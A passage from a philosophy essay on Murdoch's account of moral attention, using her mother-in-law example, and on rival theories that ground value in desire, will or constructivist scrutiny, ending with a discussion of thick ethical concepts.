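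Hampshire wanted people to have as many possible actions clearly in mind as they could. Murdoch's ideal, by contrast, was a person who attends so well that she has no choices left and simply responds to what she sees. Suppose a commuter sees the man slumped at the station so clearly that walking on never occurs to her, and she stops. Nora also saw only one option, but she walked past because she never registered that he needed help. An economist who counts only the options each woman took to be open can't infer a preference from either woman's behavior, even though one stopped and the other didn't.

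### Attention and what gets in its way

In the models of choice described earlier, an agent attends to whatever she takes into account. Murdoch instead uses "attention" to mean "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". She took the idea from Simone Weil (1909–1943), a French philosopher who became a kind of Christian mystic late in life. For Weil, the ultimate object of attention was God, and attending meant emptying oneself and waiting for a truth to reveal itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Murdoch, she dropped the theology and made attention more active, though some scholars think she stayed closer to Weil. M does more than wait. Murdoch kept "looking" as a neutral word for what people do, whether or not they do it justly.

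Attention in Murdoch's sense takes more than seeing accurately. The encyclopedia gives the example of Julius King, a character in one of her novels, who is quick to see other people's vanity and uses it to manipulate and harm them.

Murdoch thought that the main obstacle to attention was fantasy. Fantasy comes from the self, but it isn't the same as putting one's own interests first. A person absorbed in a consoling story about herself may fail to see other people even when she has nothing to gain from it. The encyclopedia describes three ways attention can fail. Someone may, like Nora, not notice that another person calls for any effort. She may try to focus on him, but her mind goes back to her own resentments. Or she may keep her mind on him and still see him wrongly.

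Samuel doubts that simple selfishness explains M's first opinion. D does not threaten M's material interests, and Murdoch never describes M as worrying about how D will affect her life or her son's. M objects to D's accent, clothes and manners, which a woman of her class has learned to judge people by. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has complained that Murdoch shows almost no interest in such social influences. They matter to the argument because people usually absorb stereotypes without trying to. If stereotypes settle many choices in advance, Murdoch is right that seeing comes before choosing, but it is harder to credit the agent with shaping how she sees.

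### How literally to take "vision"

Philosophers disagree about what Murdoch means by seeing. Gomes points out that "moral vision" could mean seeing moral things, as colour vision means seeing colours, or a way of seeing that is itself moral, as blurry vision is blurry.

If we literally see moral properties, then perception presents us with kindness or cruelty as it does with shapes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Silvia Panizza reads Murdoch as holding that we perceive moral properties directly, because concepts are deeply involved in perception itself. Gomes thinks that a literal reading fits badly with Murdoch's repeated statements that vision is a metaphor. He takes a looser reading more seriously, one close to McDowell's, on which "seeing" means being sensitive to what situations require. But Murdoch also wrote that fantasy can hide a blade of grass from us just as it can hide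 other people. This suggests that seeing can be a moral achievement even when its object has nothing to do with morality.

Gomes ultimately rejects the idea of a special moral kind of vision. M's new words for D, such as "spontaneous" and "youthful", are ordinary, and Murdoch thought that even "red" might be a concept that one could keep learning forever. M has to find the right concepts for one particular person, which is difficult whether or not the concepts are moral.

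The literal reading also fits M's own case poorly, because if D is dead, M can't see her and can look again only by remembering and thinking. Panizza's reading may still be right about people who meet face to face. The argument about choice needs only the weaker claim that D can come to strike M differently without M deciding anything about how to treat her.

### Whether the inner depends on the outer

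A critic may accept all this and still deny that M has done anything. The argument Murdoch took most seriously starts from how people learn words for mental acts. A child learns the word "decide" by watching people who say they have decided and then act. The critic concludes that this outward pattern is all there is to deciding. Philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein said something similar about the word "red". In their view, it matters whether a driver stops at a red light, but not what private image of red he has, if any. Since M's reflections don't change what she does, the critic thinks nothing distinguishes them from a daydream.

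Murdoch concedes part of this. She claims only that M has been active, not that M knows her own mind infallibly, and people can be active without being able to report exactly what they did. She then argues that learning a word from other people is only the beginning of understanding it. Our image of courage at forty differs from the one we had at twenty. A man who asks himself whether what he feels is really repentance is using a public word, but what it means to him depends partly on his own history. So the situations in which people first learn such words don't fully determine what the words later mean to them.

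This is a good answer to the claim that outward patterns are all there is to our concepts of the mind. It doesn't show that M's reflections are serious thinking, but they do meet Hampshire's requirement that thought aim at a conclusion "whether in action or in judgement", since M reaches a judgement about D. In another passage that Murdoch quotes, he required thought to aim at some result in the external world. On that stricter test, a historian who privately concluded that a dead king was a coward would only have been daydreaming.

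### Whether M would choose differently

The critic could better reply that M's new view is a change in what she would do. Murdoch considers a version of this in which M's change of view means only that she would say different things about D if she spoke her mind. We can extend this to choices. Suppose D comes back from abroad, and M has to decide whether to leave a ring to D or to a niece. Good manners allow either choice. A few years ago M would have left it to the niece, and now she would leave it to D. If we count all such possible choices, M's preferences have changed, and a choice-based theory can describe the change.

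Murdoch objects that a statement about what M would say could be true even if nothing had happened in M's mind in the meantime, since people sometimes just find that they have a new opinion. But M worked to reach hers, and a list of her dispositions leaves out that effort.

Two more mothers-in-law help show what else the list might leave out. Ruth started with as low an opinion of her daughter-in-law as M had of hers, then began taking a medicine that makes her fond of everybody. Joan still sees her daughter-in-law as vulgar, but for her son's sake she has resolved to favour her whenever she can and to praise her even to close friends. Each of the three women would leave the ring to her daughter-in-law, but only M has reconsidered what the younger woman is like.

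The critic can separate the three by adding more dispositions. Joan would still wince at an accent that no longer bothers M. If M learned that D's artless remarks had all been calculated, she might leave the ring to the niece after all, but Ruth would stay just as fond because of her medicine. But wincing isn't a choice, and the critic set out to describe M's new view in terms of possible choices.

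Another argument is that M's view of D explains her choices. M would leave D the ring because she sees her as warm and spontaneous. It would be strange to say that M sees her as spontaneous because she would leave her the ring. A behaviourist may answer that "how M sees D" is only a name for the whole set of M's dispositions towards D, and that a set can't explain its own members. But then the behaviourist needs another explanation of why those dispositions change together. One discovery about D's character could alter what M would say about her, whom she would leave the ring to and whether she would invite her for Christmas. We would expect this if M has a view of D that guides all these things.

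So the dispositional reply is right that a change of view usually changes some of the choices a person would make. Mentalists like Dietrich and List can accept this, since they regard preferences as states that explain choices. But the reply doesn't show that M's view consists of the choices it would lead to.

### Whether Murdoch misread the existentialists

Murdoch called her opponents existentialists, a label she applied to Hampshire, Hare and A. J. Ayer as well as Sartre, although only Sartre claimed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the philosopher Richard Moran among the critics of her account of existentialism. Her own essay gives some reason to doubt that account. She quotes Sartre's remark "Quand je délibère les jeux sont faits", which she takes to mean that the die is already cast when I deliberate. This sounds very much like her own claim that most of the business of choosing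 is over by the time people explicitly choose.

Murdoch treats Sartre's remark as a sign that he was inconsistent, and as a step towards fatalism. But if he meant that people choose their values long before they deliberate, he didn't see the agent as a shopper, and his view was closer to hers than she thought. In that case she misread Sartre, but her argument would still count against anyone who thinks that only outward conduct matters. Her evidence suggests that Hampshire came close to thinking so.

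### Whether M is deceiving herself

M may also have talked herself into liking D. Murdoch admits that M's motives might have included love for her son and reluctance to think of him as unfortunate, and that some people would say she was deluding herself. She simply asks the reader to imagine a case in which M is moved by justice or love. Katsafanas (2024), in *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego*, objects that this gives us no reason to think M's later view is more accurate, since impartial observers might agree with her earlier one. M's discovery that she was jealous and probably snobbish is a good reason to distrust her first opinion, but it isn't yet a reason to trust the second.

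Katsafanas identifies four things that Murdoch associates with better vision: attention, a less selfish outlook, a deeper grasp of the relevant concepts, and love. He argues that a person can have all four and still see things badly. He imagines a woman who reads websites about traditional wives, reflects sincerely on what it is to be a wife, and concludes that she should be subservient to her husband. He also discusses Harriet, from Murdoch's novel *The Sacred and Profane Love Machine*. Harriet is attentive, selfless and full of love, but she suspects nothing during her husband's nine-year affair and plays it down when she learns of it. Katsafanas concludes that Murdoch was trying to free people from defective ways of seeing and wasn't offering a test for correct ones.

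A defender might say that Harriet can't have been very attentive if she missed so much. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes between attention as trying to see someone justly and attention as succeeding. If M has succeeded, then by definition she sees D as D really is, but she may not be able to tell whether she has succeeded. If she has only tried, she may be wrong. When D is dead, M can't even check her new opinion by watching how D behaves.

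This worry affects Murdoch's further claim that M has discovered what D is really like, but not the first four steps of the argument. If M persuaded herself to like D because she couldn't bear to think that her son had made a mistake, we would think less of her, but we would still be judging something she had done in her own mind.

### Which claim about choice the argument damages

Murdoch's example counts most strongly against the evidential claim, that an agent's choices are enough for an observer to recover her outlook. An observer with a complete record of M's conduct towards D would find only courtesy, and would have no reason to suspect that M's opinion of D had ever changed. Asking M might not help either. In the station example, a defender of the claim could count answers to questions as choices, but M is polite enough to have praised D warmly even when she thought her vulgar. What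 M would do with the ring is informative, but if D is dead, M will never have to decide.

The damage to the representational claim is less clear. If preferences are states of mind, M's ranking has changed, because she used to wish that her son had married someone else and now she doesn't. But her new ranking doesn't show that she now sees D as simple rather than vulgar, and Ruth might have the same ranking without having reconsidered anything. A defender could list finer options, such as "having a spontaneous daughter-in-law" and "having a vulgar one". But M may have preferred the first all along, in which case the change would be in which one she thinks she has. As with the last apple, whoever lists the options must first know how M sees things.

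Murdoch's argument does not refute most forms of the constitutive claim. She assumes in her example that M sees D as she really is when M is just and loving, and does not derive this from anything M does. A preferentialist can reply that the preferences that make things valuable are the ones people have after they have looked carefully. Someone who gives the will a larger role can say that M chose what sort of person to be when she decided to look again, and that her new view of D follows from that choice. Murdoch anticipated a related objection, in which an existentialist tells his rivals that they have merely chosen their picture of the mind. She answered that a theory can recommend a way of living without being an object of free choice. This answers the existentialist but doesn't prove that value is independent of the will. Her argument is much more damaging to the view that value first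 appears at the moment of overt decision, when the will picks among neutral options, because M changed her mind about D's worth without any such moment, through many small efforts to be fair to her.

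## Theories that ground value in will or desire, and their critics

Philosophers who trace value to the agent now usually ground it in desires, judgements about reasons or commitments that precede her choices. Few would defend the view, which Murdoch illustrates with a shopper, that an agent makes a neutral option valuable by choosing it. Those who ground value in these earlier states need to explain what the agent perceives before she wants or wills anything, and their critics suspect that value is already present at that stage.

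The debate is mostly about reasons, meaning facts that count in favour of doing something. If an experience will be painful, that is a reason to avoid it. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang asks what makes that fact a reason. Externalists answer that it is simply a fact that pain gives us such a reason. Internalists trace the reason to our desires, such as the desire to avoid pain that we would have if we were fully informed. Voluntarists trace it to an act of will, such as adopting a principle of avoiding pain. All three can accept that the reason is the fact that the experience will hurt, but they disagree about what makes that fact a reason.

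### Reasons that depend on desires

Many internalists are Humeans, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Mark Schroeder illustrates their view in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007) with Ronnie, who loves dancing, and Bradley, who can't stand it. If there will be dancing at a party they could both go to, that gives Ronnie a reason to go but not Bradley, and the obvious explanation is that they want different things. Humeans hold that every reason to act depends on a desire in some similar way.

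On this view, Ronnie can have the reason without judging that dancing is good, and even without knowing that there will be dancing. People can also think they have a reason when they don't. In a case from Bernard Williams, a man who wants a gin and tonic mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams denied that the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it.

Nora walked past the slumped man at the station without noticing that he needed help. If she wants people in trouble to get help, a Humean can say that she had a reason to stop and missed it. Carl saw that the man needed help and didn't care, so on this view he may have had no reason to stop. Many people find this hard to accept. A Humean can still call Carl callous, or look for something else he wants that helping would have served, but Carl may have no such desire.

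Samuel agrees with Humeans that people come to a choice with so much history behind them that the will adds little. But he objects that Humeans treat a person as mostly passive in acquiring her outlook, because he considers acquiring it the main work of agency. Humeans can reply that people do work on their outlooks, and that a woman who wants to be fair has a reason to look again at someone she dislikes. This reply explains her effort by her desire for fairness, and Murdoch would then ask how fairness came to seem worth wanting.

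### Endorsing a desire

Constructivists hold that truths about reasons depend on what rational agents would accept under specified conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out the best-known Kantian version, Christine Korsgaard's. In Korsgaard's view, a person who wants something can step back and ask whether the desire gives her a reason. It does if she can endorse acting on it under a principle that holds for everyone. She also values herself under particular descriptions, which Korsgaard calls practical identities. In the encyclopedia's example, Camille is an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover, and these roles bring obligations to her pupils, compatriots and friends if she endorses the roles on reflection.

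Korsgaard argues that people who deliberate confer value on their own ends, and so must value the rational capacity that confers it, which she calls humanity, both in themselves and in others. On her view, a Mafioso can't justify his conduct on universal principles, so he fails as a rational agent by a standard that applies to everyone who acts. Critics reply that a condition of something's value need not be valuable itself. Similarly, a joke is funny only if somebody could laugh at it, but that person doesn't have to be funny.

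In this theory, what comes before willing is the desire that the agent steps back from. Pendlebury (2025) describes critics who think that Korsgaard's image turns desires into alien, brute impulses that couldn't be even provisional reasons. Several of them doubt that she means this. If she does, the objection is serious, because an impulse that presents nothing as attractive gives the reflecting agent nothing to endorse. Samuel quotes a similar challenge from Donald Regan, who asked what "reflecting" and "choosing" amount to if there are no standards of value outside ourselves.

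Korsgaard answers that the standards come from what it is to act at all, much as the standards for a house come from its function as a shelter. This may explain why some principles fail, but many ends pass, from gardening to astronomy, and a person who takes up one of them has usually found something in it that attracts her. Korsgaard may be able to allow for this. *Animal Selves and the Good* holds that everything good must be good from the point of view of a self, and that animals have unified selves to varying degrees. A dog presumably doesn't test its interest in food against a universal principle, so on this view food can matter to a creature that never endorses anything.

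### Judgements that survive scrutiny

Sharon Street defends a constructivism closer to Hume. Guardo quotes her definition in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. A fact is a reason for an agent to do something if the agent's judgement that it is a reason would survive scrutiny from the standpoint of her other judgements about reasons, so the standard comes from the agent herself.

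*Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard seminar, gives Street's account of how this scrutiny works. Suppose a woman judges that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome immediately and knows that flying is the only way. Street thinks that she can't, in full awareness, also judge that she has no reason to board a plane. Even if she didn't know that flying was the only way, her own judgements would still imply that she had a reason to fly. When two of her judgements conflict, the deeper one takes precedence, and a judgement's depth depends on how strongly she holds it and how central it is to her outlook. A person who wants both a bowl of chili and a long life has conclusive reason not to eat the chili if it contains peanuts that would kill her, even if she doesn't know they are there.

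Street's list of evaluative attitudes includes desires, considered judgements, and an unreflective tendency to experience a fact as counting in favour of doing something. This tendency is close to perceiving something as good. Street can therefore agree with Murdoch that how things strike people comes before their choices. But she denies that these experiences correspond to any value independent of everyone's attitudes.

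The handout also contains an objection. If I judge that my brother must get to Rome, it follows from my point of view that he has a reason to fly, but my judgement doesn't give him one. So even in a person's own case, we need a further assumption to move from what follows from her point of view to what she really has reason to do. Street says she relies only on an analysis of what valuing is. The assumption may be true, but it looks like a separate view about reasons.

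*A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* raises the related worry that constructivism leaves people less room to be mistaken about their own reasons than constructivists suggest. M, the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example, already cared about being fair, so her own standards counted against her first opinion. By the same test, a contented snob who judges people by their accents and has no deeper commitment to fairness would have made no mistake. Street accepts consequences like this, but Korsgaard thinks the snob would still be violating the requirements of rational agency.

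### Commitments that create reasons

Chang gives the will a smaller role. She describes someone choosing between a career as a philosopher and one as a trapeze artist. This person has imagined both lives vividly, taken advice from people whose judgement they respect and gone over the considerations repeatedly. They are now practically certain that the reasons have, in Chang's phrase, run out without settling the matter. If the choice were between chicken pot pie and roasted squab for dinner, the person could just pick one. With the careers, it seems appropriate to go on deliberating, although there seems to be nothing left to find out.

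Chang explains this by proposing a further stage of deliberation. The chooser first weighs what Chang calls given reasons, which come from her desires or from facts about value. When these don't settle the choice, she can will a consideration, such as the thrill of performing under the big top, to be a reason for her, and so make herself someone who has most reason to join the circus. This seems to count the thrill twice, since she had already weighed it. Chang replies that one consideration can provide two reasons if their force comes from different sources, as an apple can exert both a gravitational and an electromagnetic force on another object.

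Chang (2013), in *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, applies the idea to love. In her example, you are dating Harry, who is in hospital, heavily sedated, with a full bedpan. If you haven't committed to him, this strikes you as a matter for the nurses. After you commit, it may strike you as a reason, perhaps an urgent one, to empty the bedpan yourself. Chang thinks that committing to Harry is willing his interests to be reasons for you, and compares it to stipulating what a new word means. The act of will comes before the change in how things look, which reverses the order in Murdoch's argument.

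But Chang holds that the will depends on given reasons, which it doesn't create. People can will a consideration to be a reason for an action only if it already counts in favour of that action. In normal circumstances, nobody can make the fact that she is wearing red shoes a reason to give someone a kidney. Chang also grants that willing presupposes that some things are already reasons, just as stipulating a word's meaning presupposes that other words have meanings. These limits on the will help her answer the standard objection to voluntarism, that a Mafioso could give himself reasons to kill his enemies by willing their deaths. On her view, willing can create reasons only when given reasons don't settle what to do, and the Mafioso's given reasons presumably rule out murder.

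Samuel complains that Chang treats the earlier reasons as given and so leaves out the most important activity, setting up the choice. Chang's career-chooser does much of this, since she imagines, reconsiders and asks other people. The complaint is stronger against the idea that she can tell when she has finished. If she has only ever seen the circus as a place for show-offs, she may be practically certain that her reasons have run out when she has still failed to see something about it.

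### Knowing before willing

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas held that every movement of the will follows an act of apprehension, a view later writers summarized in the saying that nobody wills what they don't first know. The will can in turn direct the intellect to think about something. To avoid an endless regress, Aquinas argued that the series of acts must begin with the intellect, because not every apprehension needs a prior act of will.

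Almost everyone accepts that a person must have some idea of a thing in order to will it. Ronnie can't decide to go to a party he has never heard of. Aquinas also held that the will moves only towards what the intellect presents as good. He can allow that people often will what is bad for them, because the thing only has to appear good. A Humean denies that it has to appear good at all, since she thinks Ronnie needs only a neutral description of the party and a liking for dancing.

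Max Scheler, a German philosopher writing in the 1910s, held that we grasp values primarily through feeling. In *Formalism in Ethics* he distinguished states such as a headache from feelings that are directed at values, roughly as sight is directed at colours. We can find a stranger repellent or a room friendly before we can say which features make them so. Scheler thought that our striving is based on values we feel in this way, and that a clear picture of the goal may come only later.

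Feeling something's value is plausibly different from striving for it, though a Humean may suspect that the feeling is just a desire. Someone who reads about a generous act from the fourteenth century may be moved by its goodness without wanting to do anything about it. This doesn't show that all striving begins with such a feeling. It isn't obvious, for example, that an infant reaching for a rattle first feels the rattle's value.

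Elizabeth Anscombe reached a similar view in *Intention* (1957) by asking which explanations of a want make sense. She wrote that the primitive sign of wanting something is trying to get it. But suppose a man says he wants a saucer of mud, and we ask him what for. He doesn't mean to do anything with it, and he doesn't find it beautiful or interesting or enjoy the smell. He just wants it. Anscombe thought we would no longer understand him, because he hasn't told us in what respect the mud is desirable.

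Anscombe didn't require the aspect to be morally good or even sensible. It would be enough if the smell reminded him of the river where he grew up. Her toughest case is Satan in *Paradise Lost*, who resolves that evil shall be his good. She answered that we can still ask what is good about that, and that Satan might reply that he keeps his liberty intact by refusing to submit.

### The man who turns on radios

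Warren Quinn sharpened the challenge in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). He imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on a radio whenever he sees that one is off. He isn't trying to hear music, news or anything else. The disposition serves no further purpose, and he sees nothing good in a radio's being on. Quinn couldn't see how such a state would give him even a weak reason to turn on a radio within easy reach.

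We have no idea why this man would bother to turn on radios, yet an economist could easily model his choices. Whenever he has both options, he chooses "radio on" over "radio off", so his choices obey the weak axiom, and we can represent them by assigning 1 to "on" and 0 to "off". If a preference is only a pattern in choices, he prefers radios to be on in the same sense that Lena, who always took the train to work, prefers the train.

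Humeans usually reply that the man who switches on silent radios has no desire in the ordinary sense. People who want something also tend to think about it, look forward to it and feel frustrated when they can't have it. Suppose we add such features one at a time. If silent radios make him tense, he has a reason to switch them on, but only because tension is unpleasant and anyone would want to be rid of it. If silent radios merely catch his eye, we still don't understand why he switches them on. If a silent radio seems to him to call for switching on, we begin to understand his point of view, though it is eccentric. But then switching it on appears valuable to him, and the example was meant to exclude any appearance of value.

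The case is therefore most damaging to theories on which a bare disposition to choose can create value or give someone a reason, and much less damaging to constructivism. Quinn's man doesn't judge that a radio's silence is a reason, so there is no judgement for Street's procedure to test. Korsgaard can say that he has an impulse he hasn't yet endorsed. Chang can deny that he could will the silence to be a reason, because it doesn't count in favour of anything.

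The example also does not establish that the good a person sees is independent of her. A Humean can accept that an action makes sense only when something about it appeals to the agent, and then explain that appeal by her psychology. Part of our reaction may come from how odd the radio case is. People hum, doodle and step over cracks in the pavement for no purpose, and we don't usually find this baffling. But few of us would think that a doodler who stopped had failed to do something she had reason to do.

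### Desire as an appearance of good

If Quinn's man lacks a real desire because nothing looks good to him, perhaps to desire something is for it to look good to you. Dennis Stampe proposed this in *The Authority of Desire* (1987), where he compared desire to perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them and found them equal. Similarly, a cigarette may go on looking good to a woman who is convinced that she shouldn't smoke it, and she isn't contradicting herself, because something can look good to her without her believing that it is.

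The comparison also explains why desires have some authority. If a wall looks white, we have some reason to think it is white, unless we learn that the lighting is misleading. Similarly, if rest looks good to a tired climber, that is some evidence that it would be good. But if she has hypothermia and knows what the cold does to people, she can distrust her desire to lie down in the snow.

Graham Oddie, in *Value, Reality, and Desire* (2005), develops this into an account of how people learn about value, in which desires are the data. He allows desires to vary with perspective, just as a nearby tree looks larger than a distant one without either appearance being faulty. A father's stronger desire for his own child's recovery need not imply that other children matter less. Sergio Tenenbaum's version, in *Appearances of the Good* (2007), relies less on perception. He thinks a desire presents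 its object as good from a particular perspective, and the agent then has to work out what is good overall.

If wanting a cigarette involves its appearing good, as these proposals suggest, that appearance can be misleading, and satisfying the desire needn't achieve anything worthwhile. Desires would then be evidence of value rather than its source. A Humean who accepts this account of desire can resist that conclusion by holding that whether something is good, like whether it is funny, depends partly on how it strikes us.

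Some support comes from theories of valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of emotions and desires. In *On Valence*, Carruthers defends the view that valence represents adaptive value over the view that it is a command, such as "more of this!" If he is right, intuitive decisions in humans and other animals draw on something like an appearance of value. But adaptive value is not the same as goodness, and sweet food may seem valuable to a diabetic even though it will harm them.

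Critics also object that animals and small children want things without having a concept of good. Chang, following Joseph Raz, thinks that something can strike a person as giving her a reason even if she has only a minimal concept of something counting in favour. This may answer the objection about small children. For animals, a defender probably has to say that an appearance of good requires no concepts, and then explain how it differs from an urge.

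### Wanting what looks bad

Michael Stocker argued in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) that philosophers had tied motivation too closely to apparent value. Someone in despair may see clearly that a thing would be good and feel no desire for it, which counts against the claim that we are attracted to whatever looks good. Stocker also thought that people can want to do harm because it is harmful, which challenges the view that we desire only what seems good to us.

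David Velleman attacked the second claim in *The Guise of the Good* (1992). We regard something as true both when we believe it and when we assume it for the sake of argument, but belief, unlike assumption, aims at the truth. To want something is to regard it as something to bring about, and Velleman thought this attitude need not aim at the good. Kieran Setiya drew a similar conclusion about action in *Reasons without Rationalism* (2007). On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a belief about why they are acting, but needn't think the reason is a good one.

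Suppose a woman smashes her favourite plate after a quarrel, knowing it will help nobody and that she will regret it. A defender of Anscombe or Tenenbaum can reply that smashing it still appealed to her in some respect, perhaps as a release or as a fitting response to the day. This is often believable. An act can appear good to her in one respect even while she firmly judges it to be bad.

The reply is empty if the defender's only evidence that smashing the plate appeared good to her is that she smashed it. He needs some other sign, such as her looking forward to the crash or her disappointment when the plate bounces. If there is no such sign, we should conclude that she had an urge and acted on it. Cases like this make it doubtful that every desire is an appearance of good. They don't make the radio man less puzzling, since someone who acts on an urge that holds no appeal for her is as puzzling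 to herself as he is to us.

### What a fully informed person would want

Desires often rest on mistakes, as in the case of the man with the petrol, so most desire theorists count only the desires that people would have under better conditions. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counted those that would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. He wanted the process to be free of value judgements, and he excluded evaluative language, the influence of prestigious people and artificially induced feelings. The last exclusion would rule out the medicine that made one of the mothers-in-law in the previous section fond of everybody.

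In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk will make him worse. Railton asks what a fully informed version of him, Lonnie-Plus, would want the actual Lonnie to want, and the answer is clear liquids. Asking what the informed self would want for Lonnie, rather than for himself, avoids some odd results. For example, Lonnie-Plus has no use for a medical handbook, but he may well want Lonnie to consult one.

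In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis argues that to value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict can want a drug without valuing it. He holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, meaning the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Such acquaintance is closer to what Murdoch meant by attention than a list of facts is.

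These theories handle ignorance well, but it is less clear how they can handle someone who knows the facts and sees them unjustly. For example, two brothers, Max and Leo, might be deciding whether to visit their elderly father. Both know about the shouting, the birthday he ruined, and the night shifts he worked to pay their school fees. Max wants to stay away because he sees a bully who occasionally behaved well, while Leo wants to visit because he sees a frightened man who was bad at something difficult.

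More facts might lead them to agree, for instance if a letter turned up that explained the ruined birthday. But they might also know all the facts and still differ about which matter most. In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), Velleman pointed out that the same facts can move people differently when presented in different ways, and that "full information" doesn't specify which presentation to use. Lewis's appeal to imagination has a similar gap, because Max can imagine a visit in vivid detail and still picture it as an afternoon with a bully.

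A desire theorist could add that an ideal observer of the father must see him justly, but she then has to explain what "justly" means. If it means seeing the worth he really has, or which of his acts really matter, she has assumed the value that the idealised desires were supposed to explain. She might instead define it in purely psychological terms, as seeing him without resentment and giving equal time to every episode. But giving a beating the same time as an ordinary breakfast isn't fair, and some resentment is accurate. To decide which feelings distort Max's view and how much weight each episode deserves, she needs a prior judgement about what matters.

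The theorist could judge each brother's view by his own standards, as Street would. If Max cares about giving people credit for what they found hard, his view of his father may fail by that standard. This approach presupposes no value independent of the brothers. But if Max has no such standard, he can go on seeing his father as a bully, and the theorist can't say that he is missing anything. Some philosophers accept this consequence of explaining value in terms of desire.

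Others, including McDowell and David Wiggins, give up trying to explain value in non-evaluative terms and compare it with colour. We can say that red things are those that look red to normal observers in good light. This is circular, because "red" appears on both sides, but it still connects colour with how things look. Likewise, we might say that visiting the father is good if it would attract someone who saw him justly. This account allows either brother to be wrong and keeps value connected to desire. But it no longer makes desire the source of value, because we need to know something about what the father deserves before we can tell whose desires count.

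## Whether seeing something as good splits into belief and desire

In Murdoch's example, a mother-in-law, M, comes to see her daughter-in-law, D, as spontaneous rather than undignified. One could describe M's view of D as a combination of neutral beliefs, such as that D says whatever comes into her head, and a liking or dislike for people who do that. If this description is complete, an economist can easily represent M's beliefs as probabilities, her likings as utilities, and her change of mind as a change in one or both. If it is incomplete, a model that contains only beliefs and preferences leaves something out, however many of M's choices it predicts.

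Humeans usually defend the two-part description. Their opponents claim that "spontaneous" has no neutral content that we could separate from its praise, and that seeing what a situation calls for can move people to act without a separate desire. Someone could accept the first claim, which is about concepts, and reject the second, which is about motivation. For example, M might believe that D is spontaneous, in a sense that no neutral description captures, and also happen to like spontaneous people.

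### Predicting what people will call cruel

Hare split words like "rude" into description and evaluation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Iris Murdoch, Murdoch called this separation of fact from value "the most important argument in modern moral philosophy", but rejected it. When M thinks about D, she hardly needs the words "good" and "right", and relies instead on what Murdoch called secondary moral words, such as "vulgar" and "spontaneous".

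Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concepts" for concepts such as rude in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he thought that the world guides how we apply these concepts and that they also guide action. Whether a remark is rude depends on what it is like, and its rudeness is often a reason not to make it. We learn much less about what a thing is like when it is described with thin concepts, such as good and wrong.

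In 1981, John McDowell argued against splitting thick concepts by imagining an outsider who joins a close community with its own understanding of some virtue or vice. If "cruel" combined a neutral description with disapproval, the outsider could learn the description, ignore the disapproval, and predict which new acts the insiders would call cruel. McDowell thinks she couldn't, because even with a long list of past cases, she might find no neutral pattern she could apply to new ones.

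The outsider might start with "causes deep suffering", but Hilary Putnam gives two counterexamples. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who debauches a gifted young person to stop them fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels any obvious pain. The outsider can add an exception for surgeons and a clause about wasted talent, but to anticipate the next exception she has to understand why the insiders care about cruelty.

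In a passage that Elstein and Hurka (2009) quote at length in *From Thick to Thin*, McDowell accepts that an outsider could predict how a community will use a word without sharing its admiration, but not without at least trying to make sense of that admiration. A torturer who knows exactly why people hate cruelty may be an excellent judge of what is cruel. The argument therefore doesn't support the claim about motivation.

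In *Companions in Love*, Bergqvist (2019) finds a similar thought in Murdoch. When two people's outlooks differ deeply enough, one may not see how the other applies a word to new cases, or what the point of doing so is. If M's son wanted to know which of D's friends his mother would think vulgar, a list of the accents and hats she had disliked would be of only limited help.

### What the replies concede

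Simon Blackburn thinks we need to keep the description and the reaction apart in order to criticise how people combine them. His example is the word "cute", applied to grown women. The men who use it, he says, react with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To object to this, we must be able to say that the appearance doesn't merit the admiration. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, describes him as denying that there are any thick concepts. In Blackburn's view there are only loaded words, which people use to convey attitudes that aren't part of the concepts the words express.

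Blackburn concedes that people regularly praise and blame each other with such words, but he denies that the words have to carry a fixed evaluation. "Frugal" is usually a compliment, but it is a criticism of someone whose main job is to provide hospitality. His opponents can also criticise "cute" by accepting that the word always has something to do with an infantile, unthreatening appearance, but denying that any particular feature of that sort makes it appropriate to admire a grown woman.

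One of M's changes fits Blackburn's view well. "Juvenile" and "youthful" describe much the same behaviour and differ mainly in how the speaker reacts to it. But we would also expect a juvenile person to sulk when she loses at cards, and a youthful one to ask for another game. Blackburn could count these expectations as part of the description, but then M's new word expresses new beliefs about D as well as a new attitude.

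Elstein and Hurka accept McDowell's premise for the thick concepts that matter in ethics, but deny that his conclusion follows. They argue that he considered only the crudest way to split a concept, in which a neutral description determines which cases the concept covers. A slur like "Kraut" works this way, since it applies to all Germans and adds contempt. Elstein and Hurka propose two subtler patterns.

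In the first analysis, the description only limits the kind of thing the concept applies to. To call a distribution just is to say that it is good and that it has certain features, as a distribution, that make any distribution with them good. The word doesn't specify those features, so an egalitarian and someone who wants rewards to match merit can use the same concept and disagree about which features they are. An outsider who knows only the descriptive part knows that the word applies to distributions, but she can't pick out the just ones. Jonathan Dancy objected that any descriptive meaning could stand alone as the whole meaning of some neutral term. Elstein and Hurka agree, but the neutral term here would cover every distribution, just or unjust.

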